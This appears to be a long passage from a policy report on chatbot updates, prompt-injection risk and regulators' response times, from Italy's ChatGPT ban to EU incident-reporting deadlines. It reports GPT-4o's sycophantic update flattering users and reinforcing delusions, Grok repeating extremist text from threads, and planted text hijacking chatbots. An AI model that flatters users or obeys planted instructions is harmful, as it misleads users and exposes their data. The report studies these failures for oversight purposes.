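|---|---|---|
| A new model under the old name | The developer | Text that failed in March now works |
| A system prompt that asks for a more obliging tone | The shop | The chatbot gives in more easily to what it reads |
| A filter that passes some requests to an older model | The developer | The older model is easier to hijack |
| A tool for paying refunds | The shop | A successful attack now costs money |
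| Saved notes about Ana | The product | Planted text is in the context before she types |

The filter example is realistic because one of Anthropic's filters made Fable 5.1 easier to hijack in this way. The March result can also go out of date even if the chatbot stays the same, because attackers improve, as Gray Swan's automated attacker did between July and September 2026.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

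OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company knew by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

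OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update had done well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. OpenAI did not announce it because it expected the change to be subtle. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch.

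Flattery isn't a security flaw, but an update that weakened a model's resistance to planted text would have gone through the same process. At the time, the safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, but planted text usually harms the user. OpenAI had also made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, about one every ten weeks. An outside assessment that took three months would usually have described a version that OpenAI had already replaced.

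### Grok's system prompt

xAI's trouble with Grok came from its instructions. In February 2025 users found a line in the system prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had come from OpenAI, and said the company had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

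Somebody changed Grok's prompt again in the early hours of 14 May. The chatbot began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, whatever users asked, including when one asked about a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI called the change unauthorised and restored the earlier prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change got around the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks, round-the-clock monitoring, and publication of its system prompts so that the public could give feedback on "every prompt change", as quoted by IT-Online.

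Less than eight weeks later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code brought discarded instructions back into use, and by the next day Grok was praising Hitler on X. xAI disabled it after 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One of the instructions that xAI blamed was to follow the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, which led it to repeat extremist views from earlier posts in the thread. Of all these cases, this comes closest to a security flaw, because strangers' text could steer the chatbot's answers without anyone attacking it.

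Publishing the prompts had not helped. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that a line xAI blamed for the July episode was missing from the company's published prompt history. xAI was publishing its prompts by hand, and he recommended publishing each one automatically when it goes into use. Even a complete history would show only one of the ways a company controls its chatbot. By April Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed.

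### Measuring the drift

The best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is now old. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, testing each on 100 questions the model was supposed to refuse and using the same jailbreak each time. GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 barely improved, going from 100% to 96%.

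The study became famous for a different result, an apparent collapse in GPT-4's ability to recognise prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the first version of the study had tested only primes, and that GPT-4 had mostly switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime". They argued that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost any capability. This distinction matters little for security, because a model that stops refusing attackers is just as dangerous if it still has the ability to refuse.

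*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found a larger change. The researchers had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT. Graders counted bad behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. In August 2025, the model that OpenAI offered programmers as "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, the model offered under the same name showed roughly the opposite ratio.

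The comparison covers only 14 scenarios, and a separate project carried out the August run. But GPT-4o, which both runs also tested, scored about the same each time, so a difference in method is an unlikely explanation. The study didn't measure resistance to attacks.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that none of these studies states the smallest change it could detect. This matters less for a complete reversal than for the low attack rates that developers now report. Suppose an update doubles the success rate of planted instructions from 0.2% to 0.4%. The number of independent attempts a tester needs on each version, to have an 80% chance of noticing at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, is about:

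*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

With *p*₁ = 0.002 and *p*₂ = 0.004, this comes to roughly 11,700 attempts. A developer with an automated tester can run that many after every update. Few outsiders could, and a doubling of the risk might go unnoticed for months.

### Why a test may describe a different product

Outsiders usually test models through the developer interface, or API, which lets programmers connect their own software to a model. Most of the public uses the app, which can add a system prompt, filters, memory and a router. Kirgis and colleagues compared the two and found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 did somewhat worse in the app. Because the difference went in opposite directions, a tester can't simply adjust API results to predict the app's behaviour. The researchers had turned memory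 off, so their comparison didn't include any difference it might make.

The interface can also differ between sellers. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not.

They also asked whether an outsider could match a published safety evaluation to the product people use. Seven of the nine developers they examined publish safety figures, but none provides a way to do this. None of the seven developers that run both an API and a chatbot says which dated version the chatbot uses. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't match them to the dated versions in OpenAI's API. Anthropic comes closest because it names a fixed version, but some of its figures are the worst results from several internal versions.

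One person did the scoring, using public information, and a colleague checked the evidence. The study shows that outsiders can't confirm that the released products match the tested ones, but not that they differ. The obstacle doesn't seem to be technical. Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later check that it hasn't changed.

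### The argument that law is too slow by nature

A technology can affect society too quickly for governments to protect people through law, which the legal scholar Gary Marchant calls the "pacing problem." In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls people insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. When he wrote, the United States still had no law specific to the field.

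David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, described a related dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to control. Once the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Shen (2026) argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* that AI makes the dilemma worse, partly because developers revise it quickly and nobody can see how it works inside.

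The European Union's AI Act shows how a technology can change while legislators are still writing the rules for it. Tekla Emborg explains in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) that the original 2021 proposal covered systems built for specific purposes and didn't define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT came out in 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the law.

American copyright cases illustrate how hard it is for the law to keep pace with chatbots. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, describes the lawsuit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. By May 2026 the court's file had more than 1,300 entries and the trial court was still far from a decision. Meanwhile the industry had grown so large that a judge would find it hard to rule against its basic methods, so the delay had made a ruling in the industry's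 favor more likely, although nobody had decided that it should.

However, chatbots only partly fit Collingridge's description. OpenAI replaced a misbehaving model in about a day, which the maker of a faulty car or medicine could not do. It is harder to undo the habits and businesses that people build on chatbots, such as an office's reliance on an assistant to run its mailbox, or to withdraw models that people have already downloaded. The speed of law is not fixed either. Emborg discusses letting the European Commission amend parts of the Act without the full legislative procedure, and an AI office with power to order urgent interim measures, although she thinks both would probably fall short.

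Marchant prefers soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that nobody can directly enforce in court. Thierer (2022) calls soft law the second-best option. He argues that regulators fall behind because regulations are nearly permanent as well as because innovation is fast. Soft law is quicker than regulation, but Marchant and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure compliance.

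### The powers that authorities already have

Other writers reply that much of the necessary law already exists. Dickinson (2026) writes in *Law Proofing the Future* that "fraud is still fraud." *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) lists consumer protection, product recalls and discrimination cases among the tools American authorities can use on AI, along with more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents.

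The best argument for relying on general powers is that an update can't make them obsolete, because they don't describe the product. A rule against deceiving customers applies to a shop's chatbot whichever model it runs on. An authority with such powers also doesn't have to wait for a legislature, so Italy's data protection authority could block ChatGPT within two weeks of the March 2023 leak. However, Rinehart argues that the tools exist but doesn't estimate how quickly authorities use them. Courts can also act quickly. Wilf-Townsend mentions a judge who promptly suspended the US Department of Defense's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

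Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues argue in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (2025) that general principles are not enough, and that AI needs its own rules because it is opaque, autonomous and capable of causing wider failures. In security, opacity is probably the main practical difficulty, because an authority can't act on a change it doesn't know about. Grok's rants and ChatGPT's flattery were obvious to anyone who used them, but an update that made planted e-mails twice as likely to work would not be visible from the outside.

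OpenAI's bad update lasted about five days and Grok's July instructions 16 hours, so even a regulator that acted in a week would have been too late to stop either. It could still have demanded records or required steps to prevent a repeat.

### Duties that apply to every update

Abraham and Bucknall propose attaching legal duties to updates. If an update changed a model's dangerous capabilities or its refusals by more than a set amount, the developer would have to evaluate the model again in full. If the model's answers to a large fixed set of questions changed too much, the developer would have to revise its documentation. The developer would also have to log any change to the system prompt, filters, tools or router and disclose the log within a fixed time.

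Under such a scheme the state can work slowly, because it sets the duty once and then checks whether companies comply. A developer that updates every week owes more tests and reports than one that updates every year, so updating quickly no longer helps it escape scrutiny. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which operators run automatic checks on each new version and refuse it if it fails. Wilf-Townsend also lists independent auditors as one alternative to slow courts.

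The events of 2025 suggest weaknesses in these duties. OpenAI did test its April update, and a duty to test would have caught the sycophancy only if somebody had thought to test for it. A log of prompt changes would have done little about Grok. An employee who evaded xAI's internal review in May could have evaded the log too, and in July the company apparently didn't know that the old instructions were back. Willison's automatic publication would have worked better because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting the change.

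Abraham and Bucknall expect some developers to train their models to do well on the official questions while the models' behavior drifts elsewhere. They suggest changing the questions regularly or keeping some of them secret, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. Six of the nine developers also have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way, so Abraham and Bucknall want legal protection for outsiders who test in good faith. Operators can refuse an update only while the developer still offers the old version. In 2023, OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

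### When a fast rule fixes the wrong thing

Some critics think regulators shouldn't aim for speed. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) write that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Dickinson adds that rules written for one technology tend to protect large companies, which can afford to comply. Regulators may also reuse the wrong tools. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that policymakers designed many of their tools for predictive AI, and that some of the assumptions behind them no longer hold for generative AI. The EU's 2021 proposal is evidence for both this objection and the pacing problem. If the EU had passed it at once, the new law wouldn't have addressed the general-purpose models behind ChatGPT.

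Rinehart borrows an idea from finance called a real option, which is the right to make an investment later, when more is known. A simple example with invented numbers shows how it works. A rule has an even chance of addressing the right fault, in which case it is worth 10, or the wrong one, in which case it costs 6. Passing it now is worth 2 on average:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2

If lawmakers wait a year, learn which fault matters and pass the rule only if it is right, the average outcome is 5 minus the harm done during that year. Waiting is better than passing the rule now if that harm is less than 3. But if they could repeal a mistaken rule early and lose only 1, passing it now would average 4.5, and waiting would be better only if the harm were below 0.5.

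The case for waiting is stronger for a statute, which is hard to repeal, than for a temporary order to withdraw an update. It also depends on lawmakers learning something in the meantime. They may learn very little in a year if outsiders can't tell which version of a chatbot they are testing, so even a patient regulator has reason to want companies to disclose this early.

### Facts that would separate these views

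The most obvious test of whether regulators can keep pace is how long they take to act, but the answer depends on the starting date and what counts as action. Authorities may send a letter asking questions within days and issue a binding order years later. Measuring from the day a problem becomes public to the first binding step is fairer to regulators, who can't act on problems they don't know about. If authorities using general powers regularly take that step within days or weeks, the claim that law is inherently slow is much weaker.

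Regulatory action may also leave the product unchanged. A company can pay a fine, or withdraw from one country, and keep running the same chatbot everywhere else. By comparison, OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o changed how the chatbot behaved, and the first change reached users about three days after the release began. A regulator whose order took a month but led to a lasting repair may have achieved more than one that opened an inquiry the next day.

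The hardest thing to establish is whether a duty still has any effect after a chatbot's next update. An order to remove one faulty version ends once that version is gone, even if the fault returns in the next one, whereas an order to test every later version for the fault would continue to apply, provided somebody checks. xAI voluntarily promised to publish Grok's prompts, but less than eight weeks later Grok was following a prompt line that the published history didn't contain.

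## How long regulators have taken to act on chatbots

Several authorities have restricted a chatbot within about two weeks of a problem becoming public, using laws that predate it. Final decisions take much longer, and a court has annulled the best-known decision. Hardly any of the cases were about security.

### Ten days to stop ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned from the press about a ChatGPT bug that had shown some users the titles of other people's chats on 20 March 2023. On 30 March, its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI shut off ChatGPT there. The order relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law.

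OpenAI had already repaired the bug, but the Garante had meanwhile found other problems, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes. OpenAI hadn't properly told people that it trained models on their data, or shown a legal basis for doing so. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, and OpenAI didn't check users' ages. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions, which covered privacy notices, ways to object to training, age checks and a publicity campaign, but not the software that had leaked the chat titles.

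OpenAI had until 30 April to meet seven of the conditions and reported on 28 April that it had met them. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) announced the service's return that day, 29 days after the order. OpenAI had published a notice about training, given European users a form to object or request deletion, and let users keep their chats out of training. It was still looking into how to correct false statements about people.

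Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the Garante with forcing concrete changes within weeks to a product used by hundreds of millions of people. That is fair, but the article overstates one change by listing an age verification system. In April, OpenAI only asked new users for their date of birth and existing users to confirm their age. Five months later, it chose an outside company to verify ages.

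The Garante took far longer to fine OpenAI. It decided on the fine on 2 November 2024, 593 days after the fault, and announced it on 20 December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) calls it the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to the Associated Press's *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* (2024).

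Of the €15 million fine, €9 million was for the failings over training data, transparency and age checks. Another €5.68 million was for running the publicity campaign without first agreeing its contents with the Garante. Only €320,000, about 2% of the total, related to the leak, and that was for not notifying the Garante. The Garante considered this violation minor because the leak had potentially affected only 440 Italian users and OpenAI had responded quickly. Although the case is good evidence that a privacy regulator can act fast, it is therefore weak evidence that one can make a chatbot more secure.

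### Why the fine did not survive

On 21 March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, almost three years after the fault, a single judge annulled the whole decision. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), addresses only the first of OpenAI's ten arguments, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case, so whether OpenAI broke the law remains undecided.

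Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" arrangement, a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator when a case affects people in several countries. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault, and the Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its case for a fine three weeks earlier but was still months from a decision. The judge held that the Garante had opened the case lawfully but should then have handed it to the Irish regulator.

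The Garante argued that the violations it punished had ended before February 2024, and that it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, where Europe's privacy regulators coordinate their work. The opinion allows responsibility for a case to move to another country until there is a final decision. The judge added that a court would otherwise have to examine the violations before deciding who had the power to punish them.

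Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga object in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the Court of Rome's ruling may leave nobody able to punish OpenAI for what it did before it had an Irish base. Ireland had no connection with that conduct at the time, and they think the judge never showed how the Irish regulator could have gained power over it. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that the Irish regulator will take up the allegations. The judgment says the case should have continued in Ireland, but it doesn't explain how the regulator there could have gained that power. Other national authorities had already sent their files to Ireland, and as of March 2026 none had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

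In June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land, but it does not seem to have done so. The site also reports that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018 has been annulled or is being contested, so large fines are often challenged outside AI too.

The annulment didn't affect the 2023 emergency order. The GDPR still lets any national authority take temporary measures for up to three months when it considers them urgent, so Italy could probably still act against ChatGPT within days. The Irish regulator would normally have to make the final decision.

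### DeepSeek in early 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company how it used personal data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this reply wholly insufficient and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.

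Wiz's discovery of DeepSeek's open database became public that same week, but Italy based its ban on DeepSeek's answers about privacy. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. It effectively kept DeepSeek out of the Italian market but gave the company little reason to change the product for users elsewhere.

South Korea's privacy regulator got more changes from DeepSeek. The company suspended new downloads there on 15 February, after the regulator raised concerns, and resumed them on 28 April. The suspension lasted 16 days longer than Italy's ban. The regulator had found that the app sent users' data abroad without their consent, including what they typed into the chatbot. By the time downloads resumed, DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and stopped sending prompts to a Chinese cloud company.

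Christakis and Monga use DeepSeek to show what the Rome judgment could lead to. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the company separately because it has no base in the EU. If it opened one and had it recognised a month before the first fine, that fine and every other pending case would fail under the judge's reasoning. A company would have to time this well, and it would then have a permanent regulator. But OpenAI's case shows that recognition during the proceedings can be enough to defeat a fine.

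### Grok's training data and Grok's pictures

In late July 2024, X users noticed that a default setting let the company train Grok on their public posts. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which regulates X for the EU, said it was surprised, having discussed the matter with the company for months. In early August it asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order. X agreed on 8 August to suspend its use of Europeans' posts and made this permanent in September, ending the court case. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead regulator had used these powers on AI before.

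The regulator and the court took about two weeks in total to act after the public discovery, but X had been collecting the posts since 7 May. The agreement also did not settle what should happen to models already trained on such data. The Commission opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

In the second case, in late December 2025 and early January 2026, large numbers of X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. X limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers on 9 January. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. On 12 January Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, opened a formal investigation into X. Two days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

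X first restricted Grok before any country blocked it, though regulators had already contacted the company. Public outrage, threats from regulators and worried advertisers all put pressure on X to act, so nobody can tell how much the authorities contributed. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. X's change was incomplete, because journalists could still make such pictures with Grok's separate app after the announcement.

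### Smaller orders and American lawsuits

On 17 November 2026 the Belgian data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données (APD), published an order against an app for creating personalised chatbots. The APD's *L'APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* doesn't name the company or give the date of the complaint behind the case, so outsiders can't work out how long the authority took. The APD allowed the company to train its model on ordinary conversations, because users can reasonably expect this and the company had safeguards. Training on conversations that reveal someone's health, sexual orientation or religion requires explicit consent, which the company had not obtained.

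The company has four months to comply. After that it must pay €2,000 for each day of delay, or about €730,000 for a full year. A large developer could easily afford this, but unlike a one-time fine, the payments continue until the product complies. The company rewrote part of its privacy policy during the proceedings. The parties have 30 days to appeal.

In July 2026, Italy imposed a €158,000 fine on the operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists poor privacy notices, late paperwork and weak protection of minors among the reasons.

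American states have mostly used consumer protection law. Dosi's *OpenAI in tribunale in Florida* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 on nine counts, alleging deceptive practices and harm to users. Euronews' *Gli Stati USA citano OpenAI sulla sicurezza di ChatGPT prima dell'IPO* (2026) reports that several states had subpoenaed the company over the safety of ChatGPT's users. A subpoena can force a company to hand over documents but not to change its product.

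### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission made ChatGPT the first chatbot subject to the strictest rules in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. These rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act has no category for chatbots, so the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

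ChatGPT had passed the threshold long before the designation, according to OpenAI's figures. Its search feature averaged 41.3 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025. The designation came 335 days after the end of the second period. That is slow for a test that depends on a number the company publishes itself, although the Commission also had to decide whether a law written for search engines covered a chatbot.

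OpenAI then had four months to comply, bringing the total wait to 457 days. In that time it launched the Atlas browser and replaced its main model several times. In early December 2026 the deadline was almost four weeks away, so the designation had not yet required OpenAI to change anything.

The designation may still matter more than a quick order, because its duties apply to the service whichever model it runs on. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks from illegal content and risks to minors, users' wellbeing, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Prompt injection is not listed, but the Act also requires companies to consider how deliberate manipulation of their service affects the listed risks. Planted text that makes ChatGPT give false election advice would arguably count as such manipulation.

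### What Ireland does before launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission prefers to get changes made before a product reaches the public. Its review *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025. Companies voluntarily show the regulator their plans before they process anyone's data, and the regulator recommends changes. This work is separate from its formal inquiries.

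During those five years, the Irish DPC discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies, but far fewer products lead to fines. Linkomies also reports, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, that AI now accounts for a quarter of the regulator's contacts with companies, and that 79% of those AI contacts concern generative AI.

Talks with regulators can lead a company to change a chatbot before release, as they did with Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini. In June 2023, Google postponed Bard's EU launch after the Irish regulator said it had received too little information about privacy. Bard launched there on 13 July, about a month later, with clearer information and more controls for users, and Google agreed to report back to the regulator after three months.

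The effect on Meta lasted longer. In June 2024 it agreed to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. When it resumed in May 2025, it had improved its notices and the ways people could object, and it removed identifying details from the data and filtered the model's output. Europeans got these protections without having to wait for a court ruling. The Cross-Border Data Forum writes that the new conditions bore little resemblance to the original proposal.

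These cases are good evidence for early supervision, but they are a regulator's successes, described in its own review. Nobody has compared the products it supervised with similar ones it didn't. A voluntary system can also do little when a company stops cooperating. X went ahead with Grok while talks were under way, and the regulator then needed the threat of a court order.

Critics also doubt that Ireland uses such threats often enough. PPC Land quotes noyb, a privacy group, as saying that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has announced against large American technology companies. Many of those fines are still under appeal, so the figure reflects the courts as much as the regulator. But companies have less reason to accept friendly advice if they don't expect to pay a fine for ignoring it.

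### The response times side by side

The times in the table start on the day a problem became public, with two exceptions. The time for DeepSeek starts at the release of R1, and the time for the EU's designation starts at the end of the period in which ChatGPT passed the threshold.

| Case | Starting point | First restriction or binding step | Days | Change in the product | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
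| ChatGPT, Italy | 20 March 2023 | Processing barred, 30 March 2023 | 10 | Notices, opt-outs and an age question by 28 April | €15 million fine, 2 November 2024; annulled 18 March 2026 |
| Bard, Ireland | Before launch | Launch postponed, June 2023 | None | More information and controls at launch, 13 July 2023 | Follow-up report agreed |
| Meta's AI training, Ireland | Before training | Pause agreed, June 2024 | None | New safeguards by May 2025 | Training resumed |
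| Grok's training data, Ireland | Late July 2024 | Suspension agreed in court, 8 August 2024 | About 14 | Use of the posts ended permanently in September | Formal inquiry opened April 2025 |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 20 January 2025 | Processing barred, 30 January 2025 | 10 | App left Italian stores on 29 January | Ban still in force in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | 20 January 2025 | New downloads suspended, 15 February 2025 | 26 | Privacy policy and data transfers changed | Downloads resumed 28 April 2025 |
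| Grok's pictures, several countries | Late December 2025 | Indonesia's block, 10 January 2026 | About 14 | Limits on editing photographs of real people, 14 January | British and EU investigations opened |
| Character.AI, Italy | Not published | Fine announced, 9 July 2026 | Unknown | Not published | €158,000 fine |
| ChatGPT, EU | 30 September 2025 | Designation, 31 August 2026 | 335 | None required before the end of December 2026 | First duties not yet due |
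| Chatbot app, Belgium | Date of complaint not published | Order published, 17 November 2026 | Unknown | Part of the privacy policy rewritten | Four months to comply; appeal possible |

In all five cases where the authority responded quickly, it used general powers, and the problem or the product was already in the news. These cases don't fit the claim that law is too slow by nature, though the later stages fit it better. Italy's fine took 593 days, and a court annulled it 501 days after that.

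The table probably makes regulators look faster than they are. Cases in which an authority did nothing for a year rarely make the news, and the two cases with unknown response times may well have been slow. An authority can also act faster when it restricts the whole service, because it doesn't have to work out exactly what is wrong.

### Privacy, content and children, but hardly any security

Eight of the ten cases were mainly about privacy, and two of those also involved protecting children. The other two were about harmful content and wider risks to the public. None was mainly about security, although a security fault prompted the Italian case. The American cases concern the safety of users, not whether an attacker can hijack their chatbot. The Irish review's chapter on AI technologies has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated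 decisions, but none on security. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) names companion chatbots and deepfakes among the Garante's most important work that year.

None of these authorities ordered a company to fix a prompt injection flaw. The closest publicly known step is a demand for information that the US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI in 2023, which became public that July. The commission asked about the March leak and about prompt injection, including what OpenAI was doing to reduce the risk. At least one regulator therefore knew of the problem within a year of it being named. The Irish regulator may also have raised the subject in private.

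This absence is unsurprising because EchoLeak and similar attacks had no known victims to complain, and since the flaws were fixed early and privately, regulators usually had nothing urgent to stop. Privacy failings are also easier to prove than security flaws, because an official can read a privacy notice and see what is missing, but would need a skilled tester to find out whether a planted e-mail can be used to steal the contents of a mailbox.

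Microsoft took more than seven months to fix CoSnitch, a flaw in Copilot. A regulator could have helped during that time, because users didn't know about the danger. The GDPR already requires companies to protect personal data with security that matches the risk, even if no data has been stolen. If an authority had known about the flaw, it could have demanded an explanation within days, as Italy did with DeepSeek.

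## Rules that set deadlines for developers

A regulator can't demand an explanation of a flaw like CoSnitch until it knows the flaw exists, so several laws now require companies to report problems within hours or days. These deadlines are short enough, but nearly all of them start only after something has gone wrong for real users, and none of the laws sets a deadline for finishing a repair.

### What the EU asks of the largest developers

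The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of the most capable models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, these developers have had to test their models, reduce serious risks, maintain adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents "without undue delay". They have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

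A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act doesn't give these developers a number of days. A voluntary code of practice does, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of that code, the time allowed depends on what the model helped to cause:

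| What happened | Time to report after learning of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who suffered and what the company is doing about it. The analysis of causes can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then submit a final report within 60 days.

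The code also ties developers' duties to changes in a model, much as Abraham and Bucknall propose. Developers who sign it do a full risk assessment before release and run lighter tests, which can be automated, at points they have chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training.

The code's cybersecurity duty mostly concerns threats other than prompt injection. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code requires developers to protect their models and physical infrastructure against unauthorised release, access and theft. That would apply to the theft of a model's weights, whereas a prompt injection planted in an e-mail takes the user's data without touching the weights.

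The code also leaves open which incidents a developer has to report, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. This gives developers some leeway, and a company that is unsure may prefer not to report. The EU tries to counter this by providing that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it is probably too early to know whether this will hold in practice, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

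For the first year, the Commission couldn't punish developers who ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it may not have enough staff to use these powers. When the code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They warned that watching the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" because the existing staff were so busy with urgent deadlines.

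The EU has postponed the part of its AI Act that would do most about planted text. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, were due in August 2026 but now start in December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start in August 2028. The rules require systems to resist outsiders who exploit their weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance, a description that fits prompt injection fairly well. They also set deadlines for the companies that build these systems to report incidents. Until the rules take effect, the Act's incident-reporting deadlines apply to the makers of the largest models but not to the many more companies that build products on those models.

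### Two European duties that don't depend on AI

Under the GDPR, an organisation of any size that decides how to use people's personal data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

A supplier that handles the data on the organisation's behalf must inform it without undue delay, but the law doesn't say how many hours that is. A long time can therefore pass before the 72 hours begin. After the second break-in at Fireworks in October 2026, for example, 13 days passed before Notion heard that its customers' data might be involved.

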